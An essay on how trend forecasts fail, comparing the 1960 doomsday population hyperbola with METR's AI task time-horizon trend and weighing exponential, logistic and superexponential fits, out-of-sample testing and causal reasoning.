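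Some people used the forecast without its condition. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) reports that in 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the paper was an argument for pesticides, which farmers would need to feed billions more people. In 1971 the paper was used in an abortion case before the US Supreme Court as evidence that the government had no compelling reason to favour population growth.

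### Three decades of apparent success

Demographers soon objected. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* two years later that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". It did fail, but later than he expected. In the 1970s and 1980s, the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026).

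*Science* returned to the question twice. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1975 article by James Serrin, "Is Doomsday on Target?", and his own of 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title of the second was accurate, as one can check by putting the dates into the formula:

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) | Actual compared with formula | Yearly growth the formula requires |
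|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.59 | 4.0 | 11% above | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.66 | 5.0 | 7% above | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.1 | 11% below | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 71% below | 14% |

The actual population figures are round. Quaker Earthcare Witness (2021) says world population reached 4 billion in 1974 and 5 billion in 1987, and Robert Wyman gives 6.1 billion for 2000. The 2020 figure is interpolated between 7 billion in 2011 and the 8.06 billion Yakovenko uses for 2023.

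Observers disagree about when the forecast failed. MacEachern says that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds population still ahead of the forecast in 1994 but concludes that by 2010 the data no longer supported the model. *Human Population* (2018), a set of lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, shows population following the curve until about 1999. NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026), published on the forecast date, reports that the formula gives about 131 billion people for 2025, while the United Nations counts about 8.2 billion.

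The forecast had held for three decades by 1994, which was halfway between the paper's publication and its predicted doomsday. A quantity growing along a hyperbola doubles only once in the first half of the time remaining, so the forecast had held through only one doubling, while its conclusion depended on an unlimited number of them.

### Growth turned while the total still matched

World population was still above the curve in 1987, but its growth rate had peaked about twenty years earlier. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), citing ABC News, puts the peak at about 2.3% a year in 1963. Another common estimate is 2.1% in 1968. The growth rate on a hyperbola has to keep rising, because it is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve becomes infinite. A lasting fall in the growth rate therefore contradicts the curve, whatever the total population is.

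The slowdown did not show in the total at first because population was growing faster than the formula required when the growth rate peaked. In 1963 the formula required growth of only 1.55%. Several years of growth at 2% or more put the actual population ahead of the formula's figure, and it kept most of that lead while growth slowed. Between 1974 and 1987, population rose from four billion to five, growing by an average of 1.7% a year. The required rate passed 1.7% around 1969 and reached 2.5% by 1987. The lead shrank through the 1980s and ran out in the 1990s.

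There is a simple way to see this without waiting for the total to cross the curve. On a hyperbola, the reciprocal of the population, 1/*N*, falls along a straight line and reaches zero on doomsday. Any two readings define such a line. If the population was *N*₁ in year *t*₁ and *N*₂ in year *t*₂, the line reaches zero in the year

$$t_0 = t_2 + (t_2 - t_1)\,\frac{N_1}{N_2 - N_1}$$

The slides from RPI date the third billion to 1960, the fourth to 1976, the fifth to 1988, the sixth to 1999 and the seventh to 2011. Going from three billion to four took 16 years, so doomsday was 16 × 3 = 48 years after 1976, in 2024. The same calculation for each later billion gives these dates:

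| Period | Population at start and end (billions) | Doomsday implied by growth in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1976 | 3 to 4 | 2024 |
| 1976–1988 | 4 to 5 | 2036 |
| 1988–1999 | 5 to 6 | 2054 |
| 1999–2011 | 6 to 7 | 2083 |

These dates are rough, since moving a milestone by one year changes them by several years. If we use Quaker Earthcare Witness's milestones of 1974 and 1987, the first two dates become 2016 and 2039. With either set of milestones, the projected date of doomsday was moving later by the late 1980s, while the total was ahead of schedule. After 1988 the projected date moved later by more than one year per year.

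A total such as population adds up many years of past growth, so it responds slowly when growth changes. A better check on a trend forecast is therefore the feature that has to persist for the forecast to come true. For the hyperbola this was a growth rate that kept rising, and for an exponential trend it is a constant doubling time. However, rates are harder to measure than totals, because a rate comes from the difference between two readings and errors in either affect it strongly. Someone who watches only the latest rate will see many breaks in the trend that are not there.

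In the critics' best-known objection, as The Week recounts, demographers pointed out that humanity cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This proved that the trend would end. But the formula's doubling time is half the time left, so it stays above nine months until about the middle of 2025, when the formula gives 120 billion people. The objection therefore set a latest date that was some thirty years too late to be useful. The trend ended because births fell. MacEachern puts today's birth rate at slightly less than half the 1960 rate, which is about the cut that von Foerster and colleagues had asked for.

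### How old was the trend?

A forecast's supporters naturally measure a trend's age from the first data point, which in this case made the trend two thousand years old. Yakovenko re-examined the question using population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single curve describes them. Population grew exponentially but slowly until about 3000 BCE, taking some 2,800 years to increase by a factor of 2.7. Growth then accelerated gently until around 1700, when it switched to a much steeper course, with about four times as many people added each year. The hyperbola that leads to the 2020s fits the data only from then on. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and the use of fossil fuels. In support, he shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in proportion to population from 1700 to 2000.

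On this reading, the trend was about 270 years old in 1960 and had begun with an upward break that a seventeenth-century forecaster could not have found in the data. Yakovenko's curve for the years before 1700 also reaches infinity, but in 3130. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. The two calculations use different historical estimates and different curves, and the earlier one assumes Elizabeth would have had the equation chosen in 1960.

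The Lindy formula would have given a 2,000-year-old trend a 97% chance of surviving another 67 years, and a 270-year-old trend an 80% chance. Both figures are absurd here, because everybody knew in 1960 that an infinite number of people cannot exist. This objection has less force where the threshold is possible, as it is in forecasts of AI.

Revising the forecast after the trend broke has been no easier than making it. Yakovenko refitted the hyperbola to the data since 1700, which moved the date at which it reaches infinity to 2030. Because the data have visibly departed from the hyperbola since 2000, he then modified the curve so that population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion in 2062. The modified curve closely matches three centuries of data, but the steep decline comes from the equation he chose, which is symmetrical about its peak close to 2030, and there are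 no observations yet to test it. The United Nations' estimate for 2024, about 8.2 billion, is already close to his maximum, although he cautions that UN figures run slightly higher than the World Bank series he used.

Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a different revision, in which population levels off instead of falling. In 1996 he predicted that the yearly increase in population would peak around 2007. After the peak had passed, he moved the date to 2000. Willms fitted curves with five adjustable constants to predict a ceiling for world population. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the 1960 model, suggests that a doomsday around 2100 also fits reasonably well with the exponent raised to 1.17. These forecasters could all see that the old trend had broken, but they disagreed about what would replace it.

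### Forecasts of an end that did not come

Official population forecasts were too low before 1960 and sometimes afterward. Wyman describes projections for 2000 that two leading demographers, Frank Notestein and Kingsley Davis, made in the 1940s. The world's population grew three and a half times as fast as they had projected, and North America's five times as fast. Both men had stated clearly how uncertain their numbers were. In 1947 the US Census Bureau published a range of possible future populations for the country, and within three years the actual population was above the top of the range. The bureau then raised its projections, just before growth slowed.

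Forecasters therefore got the same quantity wrong in both directions within half a century. Those who expected growth to settle down in the 1940s missed the acceleration. In 1960, others built that acceleration into an equation and failed to predict its end. But a forecaster who trusted their hyperbola for twenty or thirty years did better than many professionals, so it would be unfair to count the 1960 paper only as a failure of extrapolation.

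In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander gives two more examples of forecasts that predicted a levelling-off too early. A chart he credits to A. E. Hoekstra shows that the International Energy Agency, in successive editions of its yearly World Energy Outlook, forecast that the amount of new solar capacity would flatten out or even dip from the next year onwards. Each time, it kept growing at about the same rate as before. The United Nations also repeatedly projected that in countries where birth rates were falling, the decline would slow down, but the rates kept falling along the same line.

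In both cases the forecasters were right that the trend would eventually end. Birth rates cannot fall below zero, and annual solar installations must stop rising at some point. Alexander notes that South Korea's birth rate may have levelled off in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling. The forecasters' mistake was to say, year after year, that the trend was turning at the time of writing. An institution that does this is itself arguing year by year, and its record should have counted against it. After five editions have each wrongly announced a slowdown, a sixth announcement deserves much less trust unless it gives a new reason.

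The airspeed record did eventually level off. As Alexander understands the history, it climbed through three or four generations of engine, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Engineers improved each kind until it reached its limits, and then a better kind replaced it. Someone who studied only propellers could have been right that they were near their limits but wrong to predict that the record would level off, because turbojets were coming. The last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor, so the record still stands.

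These cases do not show how often trends break. Alexander chose his to illustrate mistaken forecasts of a slowdown, and people remember the 1960 paper because its conclusion was so extravagant. The many dull forecasts that came roughly true get little attention. The cases are more useful for showing what kind of mistake to expect. Over a few years, forecasters have erred by predicting a slowdown without a specific reason. The hyperbola predicted well for about thirty years but failed over a longer period, when it required growth that had never occurred before.

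### METR's 2025 trend against later models

METR's forecast has had a much shorter test. When the organisation published its first measurements in March 2025, the 50% time horizon had been doubling every 207 days. The best models released since then provide an out-of-sample test, which means that nobody used them to fit the curve. One can start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in February 2025 and that METR later credited with a horizon of 60 minutes, and extend the trend to the dates of three later models:

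| Model and release | Horizon on the 207-day trend | Horizon METR measured | Doublings predicted | Doublings measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 104 minutes | 214 minutes | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 150 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 191 minutes | about 719 minutes | 1.7 | 3.6 |

All three models were well above the trend. Even at a doubling every 166 days, the fast end of Kwa and colleagues' confidence interval, their horizons would have been only 119, 188 and 254 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days, roughly twice as fast as forecast.

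The miss looks larger than it was partly because the predictions start from a single model. Horizon measurements are uncertain, and if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was longer than 60 minutes, every prediction in the table is too low. Starting instead from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives predictions of about 161, 231 and 295 minutes. The later models still beat these predictions, but the first two do so by about a third rather than by a factor of two.

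METR also changed how it measured horizons. It estimated the 207 days on its original tasks, but the measured values in the table come from a larger set introduced in January 2026. On the original tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 137 minutes, so part of the apparent surprise in August 2025 came from the new tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected its estimation method, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, their horizons would be 171 and 256 minutes. None of these adjustments brings the last model, Claude Opus 4.6, near the line, because its horizon of about 12 hours was almost four times the predicted value.

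METR's trend therefore held only in part. The forecast that horizons would keep growing exponentially did well. After a year, the trend was off by a factor of less than four, while a forecast that horizons would stay at 60 minutes would have been off by a factor of 12. Forecasts that growth would soon level off also did badly. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes one, a logistic curve that a team at Wharton fitted in early 2026, which the next model exceeded. But the forecast doubling time of 207 days was too long. Even if growth returned to that pace after Claude Opus 4.6, models would reach one-month tasks in the spring of 2028, more than a year before the original central estimate of mid-2029.

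Results that run ahead of a forecast don't guarantee that the trend will continue. World population was also ahead of its curve in 1975, by 11%, even though its growth rate had already peaked. Calculating the rate separately for each successive period revealed that change. The same calculation on METR's measurements gives a doubling time of 89 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, 188 days from there to Claude Opus 4.5, and 63 days from there to Claude Opus 4.6. The measurements are too uncertain, and the two or three months between models too short, to establish that progress really slowed by half in the autumn of 2025 and then tripled in speed over the winter. A real slowdown would have to last for several releases before this test could detect it.

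## Whether the data can tell one curve from another

The noise that can hide a short slowdown also makes it hard to tell what kind of curve METR's horizons are following. Forecasters of AI progress mostly argue about three kinds. On an exponential curve, the doubling time never changes. On a logistic curve, the doubling time gets longer as the quantity nears a ceiling. On a superexponential curve, which grows faster than an exponential, it keeps getting shorter, as it did on von Foerster's hyperbola. All three kinds can closely fit the same past readings and still give very different dates for the same threshold.

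A reanalysis of METR's task results, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time. A straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic and the power law bend upwards from that line, and the saturating curve levels off. All four matched the results about equally well. These are the average dates at which they reach a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals:

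| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

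The dates at which the three rising curves reach the nearer threshold span ten months, and the dates for the further one span more than two and a half years. A METR researcher objected that METR has data back to 2019 and that the accelerating curves would fit the early years badly. In a second fit with all the models, the four shapes still scored about the same, but every smooth curve fitted poorly around a visible bend in 2024 or thereabouts.

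### When a ceiling becomes visible

A logistic curve with ceiling *K* has the formula

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the inflection point, the date when *y* reaches half the ceiling and stops gaining speed. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential

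$$E(t) = K e^{r(t - t_0)}$$

Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives the gap between them:

$$\frac{E}{y} = 1 + e^{r(t - t_0)} = \frac{1}{1 - x}, \qquad x = \frac{y}{K}$$

The gap between the exponential and the logistic depends only on *x*, the fraction of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. The logistic's growth rate has fallen from *r* to *r*(1 − *x*), so its doubling time has lengthened by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*).

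| Fraction of the ceiling | Exponential is higher by a factor of | Doublings left below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| One third | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| One half | 2 | 1 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.15 |

Suppose noise can push a reading up or down by a factor of 1.5. The gap between the curves reaches that size only when the quantity is at a third of its ceiling, with 1.6 doublings left. METR's readings are noisier. In an analysis of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reports that its results are often uncertain by a factor of two in both directions, mainly because they depend so much on which tasks are in the collection. With that much noise, a single reading cannot separate the curves until the quantity reaches the inflection point, one doubling below the ceiling.

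Several readings together can reveal a smaller gap between the curves than one reading can, if their errors are independent. The errors in METR's readings are only partly independent, because every model attempts the same tasks. Forecasters also have to estimate the matching exponential from those same readings, so if growth has already begun to slow, the fitted line will be less steep and part of the gap will disappear.

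A chart with no sign of slowing is equally weak evidence for and against a ceiling some way above the latest measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. If the ceiling were 100 hours, an exponential curve would have been only 14% too high at that point, far too little to notice, yet no model would ever reach the one-month threshold of 167 hours. METR's task collection in March 2026 also contained no task longer than 30 hours, so its estimates were least certain at the top of the chart, where a bend would have to appear.

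### A logistic fit from February 2026

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that growth had already passed its inflection point. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered a logistic curve but had put the inflection point far in the future.

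The two groups could reach such different answers because they measured errors on different scales. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and his co-authors minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. Overestimating a 150-minute horizon by 10% is then an error of 15 minutes, which counts as 225 after squaring. Overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold is an error of 0.3 minutes, which counts as 0.09. The handful of models released since late 2024 therefore determine nearly the whole curve, and on a linear axis their horizons had been rising in an almost straight line, as the middle of a logistic curve does.

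On this measure, the logistic curve had a mean squared error of 27 and METR's exponential had one of 340, which correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR had not fitted its curve to minimize this error, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They also tested every curve on the data used to fit it, because they had data on so few AI models.

Their second model gives a reason for the slowdown. It treats a model's horizon *h* as a product of two technologies that improve with the release date *d*:

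$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2 \, r(d)\big)$$

Here *b* is the base model's ability, which comes mainly from the size of the model and its training data. The term *r* is the contribution of reasoning, which companies add by training a model to work through a problem step by step before it answers. For models without this training, *r* is zero. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part matters. When both parts followed logistic curves, the inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

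Ge and colleagues also proved that the product of several logistic technologies grows exponentially at first. Its growth slows each time one of the technologies passes its inflection point, and it levels off after the last one does. On this account, extending METR's straight line means predicting that new breakthroughs will keep replacing exhausted ones. Breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but Ge and colleagues say that more are not guaranteed, and that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another one as large as reasoning is coming.

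They present this as a plausible alternative and write that continued exponential growth is also plausible. Their stated aim is "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth". But their abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that data alone cannot rule out either view. A later conference version has the unqualified title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, though it keeps the statement about fragility and adds a call for better ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

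### How the next models compared

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best horizons in the middle of 2025 were about two hours, so the simple logistic curve implied a ceiling of about four. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the month the paper appeared, had a horizon three times that ceiling. METR's lower estimates for the model are also well above four hours. Leaving out every task whose text is public, for instance, reduces the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

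This result refutes the curve with a June 2025 inflection point, but METR's original trend was also much too low. A steeper exponential would have predicted the result more accurately than either.

It also doesn't refute logistic curves in general. Anyone can refit one with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point, and the 1/(1 − *x*) formula shows why the new curve would again match the data. But a forecaster who moves the ceiling after every release is repeating the mistake of the solar forecasts. The two-part model has done somewhat better, since it stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and levels off only later. According to Newsroom America, METR still found some capabilities improving exponentially in its November update. That is evidence against a plateau in the summer of 2026, but four and a half months is too short a period for it to count heavily.

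Later results supported the paper's claim about fragility. A curve that fitted the past with a typical error of five minutes was off by about eight hours for one of the next models.

### The curve in AI 2027

Other forecasters have allowed for growth faster than exponential. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming far more capable than people within a few years. One of the models behind it extends the trend in METR's 80% horizon to estimate when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. The forecasters gave about 45% weight to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

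With their central values, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, the one after that 3.65, and so on. Even infinitely many doublings take only a limited time:

$$4.5 \times (1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

The model stops using the curve once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, so it does not forecast an infinite horizon. It also adds a separate speed-up for AI's help with AI research. Without that speed-up, the curve compares with an ordinary exponential as follows:

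| Time from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours | 1.2 |
| 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 64 hours | 9,900 hours | 155 |
| 45 months | 256 hours | infinite | – |

After a year, the curves differ by much less than the noise in METR's readings. The gap reaches a factor of two after about 19 months, and even then an exponential with a somewhat shorter doubling time would match the readings. By the third year, one curve has reached tasks that take a person a week and a half of full-time work, and the other, tasks that take about five years.

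The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, objected in a critique of the model that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction. A horizon that started at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would become infinite on the same day. Yet the forecasters had given no range of uncertainty for the 10%, and titotal thought their reasons for choosing it were weak. He also fitted two accelerating curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's data. They matched the past almost equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. When he ran the *AI 2027* curve backwards from 2025, it did not match the earlier measurements.

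The forecasters accepted part of this. They traced much of the poor match with the past to a bug in their code, paid titotal $500, and agreed that many different curves fit the data. Correcting the bug and other mistakes moved forecaster Eli Lifland's median date from August 2027 to November 2029. They rejected the 15-nanosecond example, arguing that the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

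They also defended the shape of the curve, and said that it deserved more than their original 45%. Their main argument is that an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no length at which it began to fail. To become infinite by a finite date, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some stage. They also argue that planning and correcting one's own mistakes take much the same skills in a one-year project as in a ten-year one, so the later doublings should be easier.

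titotal finds an infinite horizon unreasonable, because taken literally it would mean a task that a person could finish only with infinite time. The forecasters' original write-up had itself noted that horizons might stay finite, because METR grades an AI on its own success rate, which could go on falling as tasks get longer. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) calls the argument for an eventually infinite horizon a good one. It adds that the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to exactly how superexponential the growth is, and that there is little data on this.

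Even if the argument is right, it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks or months. If so, METR's measurements up to 2025 could not have shown it, because they stop at tasks that take a few hours.

### How little the data favour acceleration

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, thinks it is unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to the current measurements. He considers faster growth fairly likely eventually, once AI speeds up AI research, but he objects to inferring it from the existing data points, which are few, noisy and dependent on one another.

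Hilton attributes the steep recent section to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for attempts that succeed. Companies had used little computing power on this for reasoning models, so at first they could increase it very quickly. Once it uses about as much as older kinds of training, it can grow only as fast as they do, and the trend should return towards its earlier slope. Another new technique could produce another steep section, but the shape of the present one doesn't show how often that happens. Hilton also gives a theoretical reason to expect an exponential. Training a model on tasks twice as long should take about twice as much computing power, because the model learns whether it has succeeded only half as often. The horizon should therefore grow exponentially if computing power does.

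Lifland replied that he mostly agreed about the data, which he thinks hardly distinguish the two hypotheses. He relies on the conceptual arguments, and finds it very unintuitive that going from a million years to ten million should be as hard as going from one hour to ten. Hilton answers this kind of argument with a comparison to chess, where the same reasoning would imply that going from a rating of 3400 to 3500 is easier than going from 2400 to 2500. Lifland rejects the comparison because 3400 is already far above any human player.

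Both men agree that the past measurements do little to distinguish one curve from another, so a superexponential curve's close fit to METR's points should not persuade anyone that it is right. The reanalysis with four curves also tested one that becomes infinite at a definite date, and METR's data barely moved the estimate of that date from the prior.

Hilton's rule is to extend an exponential fitted to a period as long as the forecast. A one-year forecast uses the last year of data, and a five-year forecast uses the last five. So far, his rule for short forecasts has been more accurate than his expectation that growth would return to the slower trend. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about every 97 days, close to the pace of the steep section he was writing about.

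### The slope depends on where the line starts

Even a forecaster who has settled on an exponential must decide which models to include. In January 2026 METR published doubling times for three starting dates. The last column applies each of them to Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and shows when models would reach one-month tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month tasks |
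|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

Changing the starting date moves the forecast by almost a year and a half. Most other choices affect the slope much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in how long people need for each task and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested. New models have also changed the long-run slopes very little. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives METR's doubling times in mid-2026 as about 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since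 2023.

A long period gives a more precise estimate of the slope if the trend has not changed. If the trend has changed, a long period mixes the old pace with the new one, and a short recent period gives a less biased but noisier estimate. Choosing the start date after looking at the chart adds another problem, because people are drawn to the date where the line seems to bend most, and random errors alone will produce an apparent bend somewhere.

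The same choice affects claims that progress has sped up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed since October 2025, but cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Against a faster baseline, the recent progress would look like a smaller acceleration.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

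Becker, the METR researcher, suspects that the bend in 2024 is partly luck and partly due to METR's tasks increasingly resembling the ones companies train on. He attributes the resemblance to METR and the companies both needing tasks that a computer can score easily. If he is right, the measured progress is real but narrow. In *Straight lines on graphs* he adds a third explanation, that some of the harder tasks favour AI systems because they include a scoring program that a model can run repeatedly as it improves its answer.

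The results for Claude Opus 4.6 give some support to this last suspicion. Removing the public tasks lowers its horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems of this kind. The model solved several of them every time, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, usually failed them. METR takes this mainly as a sign of how much a few tasks can change a result.

Luck has become a less convincing explanation. The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) said that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". Only six data points supported that suggestion, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January 2026 update. But Kwa and colleagues made it before anyone had measured the later models, so those models are a fair test of it, and they stayed close to the faster pace. Becker himself says that luck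 becomes less plausible as data accumulate.

Part of the steepness could come from METR's scale, since Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. The best models' horizons crossed that range in 2023 and 2024. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of an hour, so this effect cannot explain the rapid growth since then.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the most systematic comparison, tested eight curves on four measures: METR's horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. The first three had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards (fitted to the logarithm of METR's horizon). Two lines did best on these three measures, one for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast,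 and one for all other models. A single straight line did best on WeirdML.

The exception suggests the acceleration is not general. On WeirdML, a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting companies have not concentrated on in training. The three measures that sped up cover mainly programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. This agrees with Becker's suspicion about narrow progress, but WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to show a bend reliably. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, and concluded that it could not determine the rate of growth.

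### Testing curves on later data

Epoch AI's method is a good model for anyone who has to choose between curves, because it judges each one by how well it predicts measurements left out of the fit. A forecaster can follow it in five steps:

1. Before looking at the results, choose several curves, including at least one that levels off and one that accelerates, and several starting dates. Choose one scale for measuring errors and use it for all of them.
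2. Fit every curve to the early measurements only, and record its predictions for the later ones.
3. Add the next measurement, fit the curves again and predict what remains. Repeat this until the data run out.
4. Average each curve's errors at a fixed distance ahead. Epoch AI used six months as its main distance and also checked shorter and longer ones, up to a year.
5. Leave out single measurements to see whether the ranking changes, and keep every curve that comes out ahead in a reasonable share of these trials.

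The third step guards against a curve that succeeds once by luck, and the fifth guards against a curve that wins only because of one model. Epoch AI set a lenient threshold, keeping any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the trials. With so few models, a stricter rule would mostly select curves by chance.

A test at six months supports forecasts about six months ahead. It cannot show which curve will be best in five years, because curves that differ enormously by then may differ by only 20% after one year. For a distant threshold, the forecaster should publish the dates from every surviving curve, with the weight given to each and the reasons for it. For the four curves at the start of this section, the forecaster would report average dates for one-month tasks ranging from November 2027 to September 2028, 95% intervals spanning March 2027 to May 2029, and the probability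 that the saturating curve is right and the threshold is never reached.

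## What causes the trend, and when the causes run out

When several curves fit the same measurements, the reasons for preferring one have to come from knowing what produces the measurements. METR's trend line shows a correlation with time, but time doesn't cause the improvement. Models released in 2026 are better than those from 2020 because companies bought more chips, ran more experiments and found better training methods. These efforts grew fairly steadily, so the date can stand in for them on a chart.

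If an outcome *Y* depends on one driver *X*, the growth rate of *Y* is a product:

$$g_Y = \varepsilon \, g_X$$

Here *g* is a growth rate and ε is the elasticity, the percentage by which *Y* rises when *X* rises by 1%. Someone who extends the trend in *Y* assumes that the product of ε and the growth rate of *X* will stay the same, usually without knowing either factor. The trend can break because *X* starts growing more slowly, or because each further 1% rise in *X* raises *Y* by a smaller percentage.

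### Unrelated series that look connected

Looking for the driver among other quantities that rose over the same years can be badly misleading. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated two unrelated random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. Each walk had 50 values. They regressed one on the other and repeated the whole procedure 100 times. The standard significance test should wrongly detect a relationship in only 5% of cases, but it did so in about three-quarters of them.

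In a second experiment, the share of false findings rose from 76% with one unrelated explanatory series to 96% with five. A random walk stays high or low for long stretches, so fifty values contain far less independent information than the test assumes. When Granger and Newbold compared the changes from one value to the next instead of the values themselves, the share fell to 8% with one series and 6% with five.

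They also cite a regression of British consumption on the money stock and one category of spending from 1947 to 1962. It explained 99% of the variation in the yearly levels and none of the variation in the yearly changes. Comparing changes does not solve the problem in every case, as they point out, but a relationship that disappears under this check needs better support.

Steadily growing series are even easier to match than random walks. On logarithmic axes, plotting any two exponentially growing quantities against each other gives a straight line. The computing power that AI companies use and the horizons of their models both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. This is consistent with computing power driving the horizons, but any other quantity that grew exponentially in those years would fit about as well.

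### Which way the causes push

Forecasters can use knowledge of causes without building a full model. In *Causal Forces*, Armstrong and Collopy (1993) classified the known influences on a series only by the direction in which they push it. Growth forces push it up whatever the recent trend, and decay forces push it down. A marketing campaign, for example, is a growth force on sales. Supporting forces push the series further in the direction it is already going. Opposing forces push it back, as when more staff leave, so employers raise pay and fewer leave. Regressing forces pull it towards a typical value, such as a baseball player's lifetime batting average.

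The researchers judged what forces were acting on 104 yearly economic and demographic series from a forecasting competition. They held back the last six years of each series and had a rule-based program forecast those years with and without the judgments. Using the judgments reduced the median error by about 4% one year ahead and 12% six years ahead. All of the six-year gain came from the 79 series whose forces were clear. For the other 25, the judgments made six-year forecasts slightly worse.

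One rule, against extending a trend that runs counter to the causal forces, had a larger effect where it applied. In 20 series with such a trend, assuming no change from the last reading gave a median error 18% smaller than extending the trend at one year ahead, and 40% smaller at six years. On another measure of error, extending the trend was slightly better at six years. In four other data collections, covering product sales, epidemics, US Navy staffing and public statistics, the rule reduced errors by about 17% over short ranges and 43% over longer ones.

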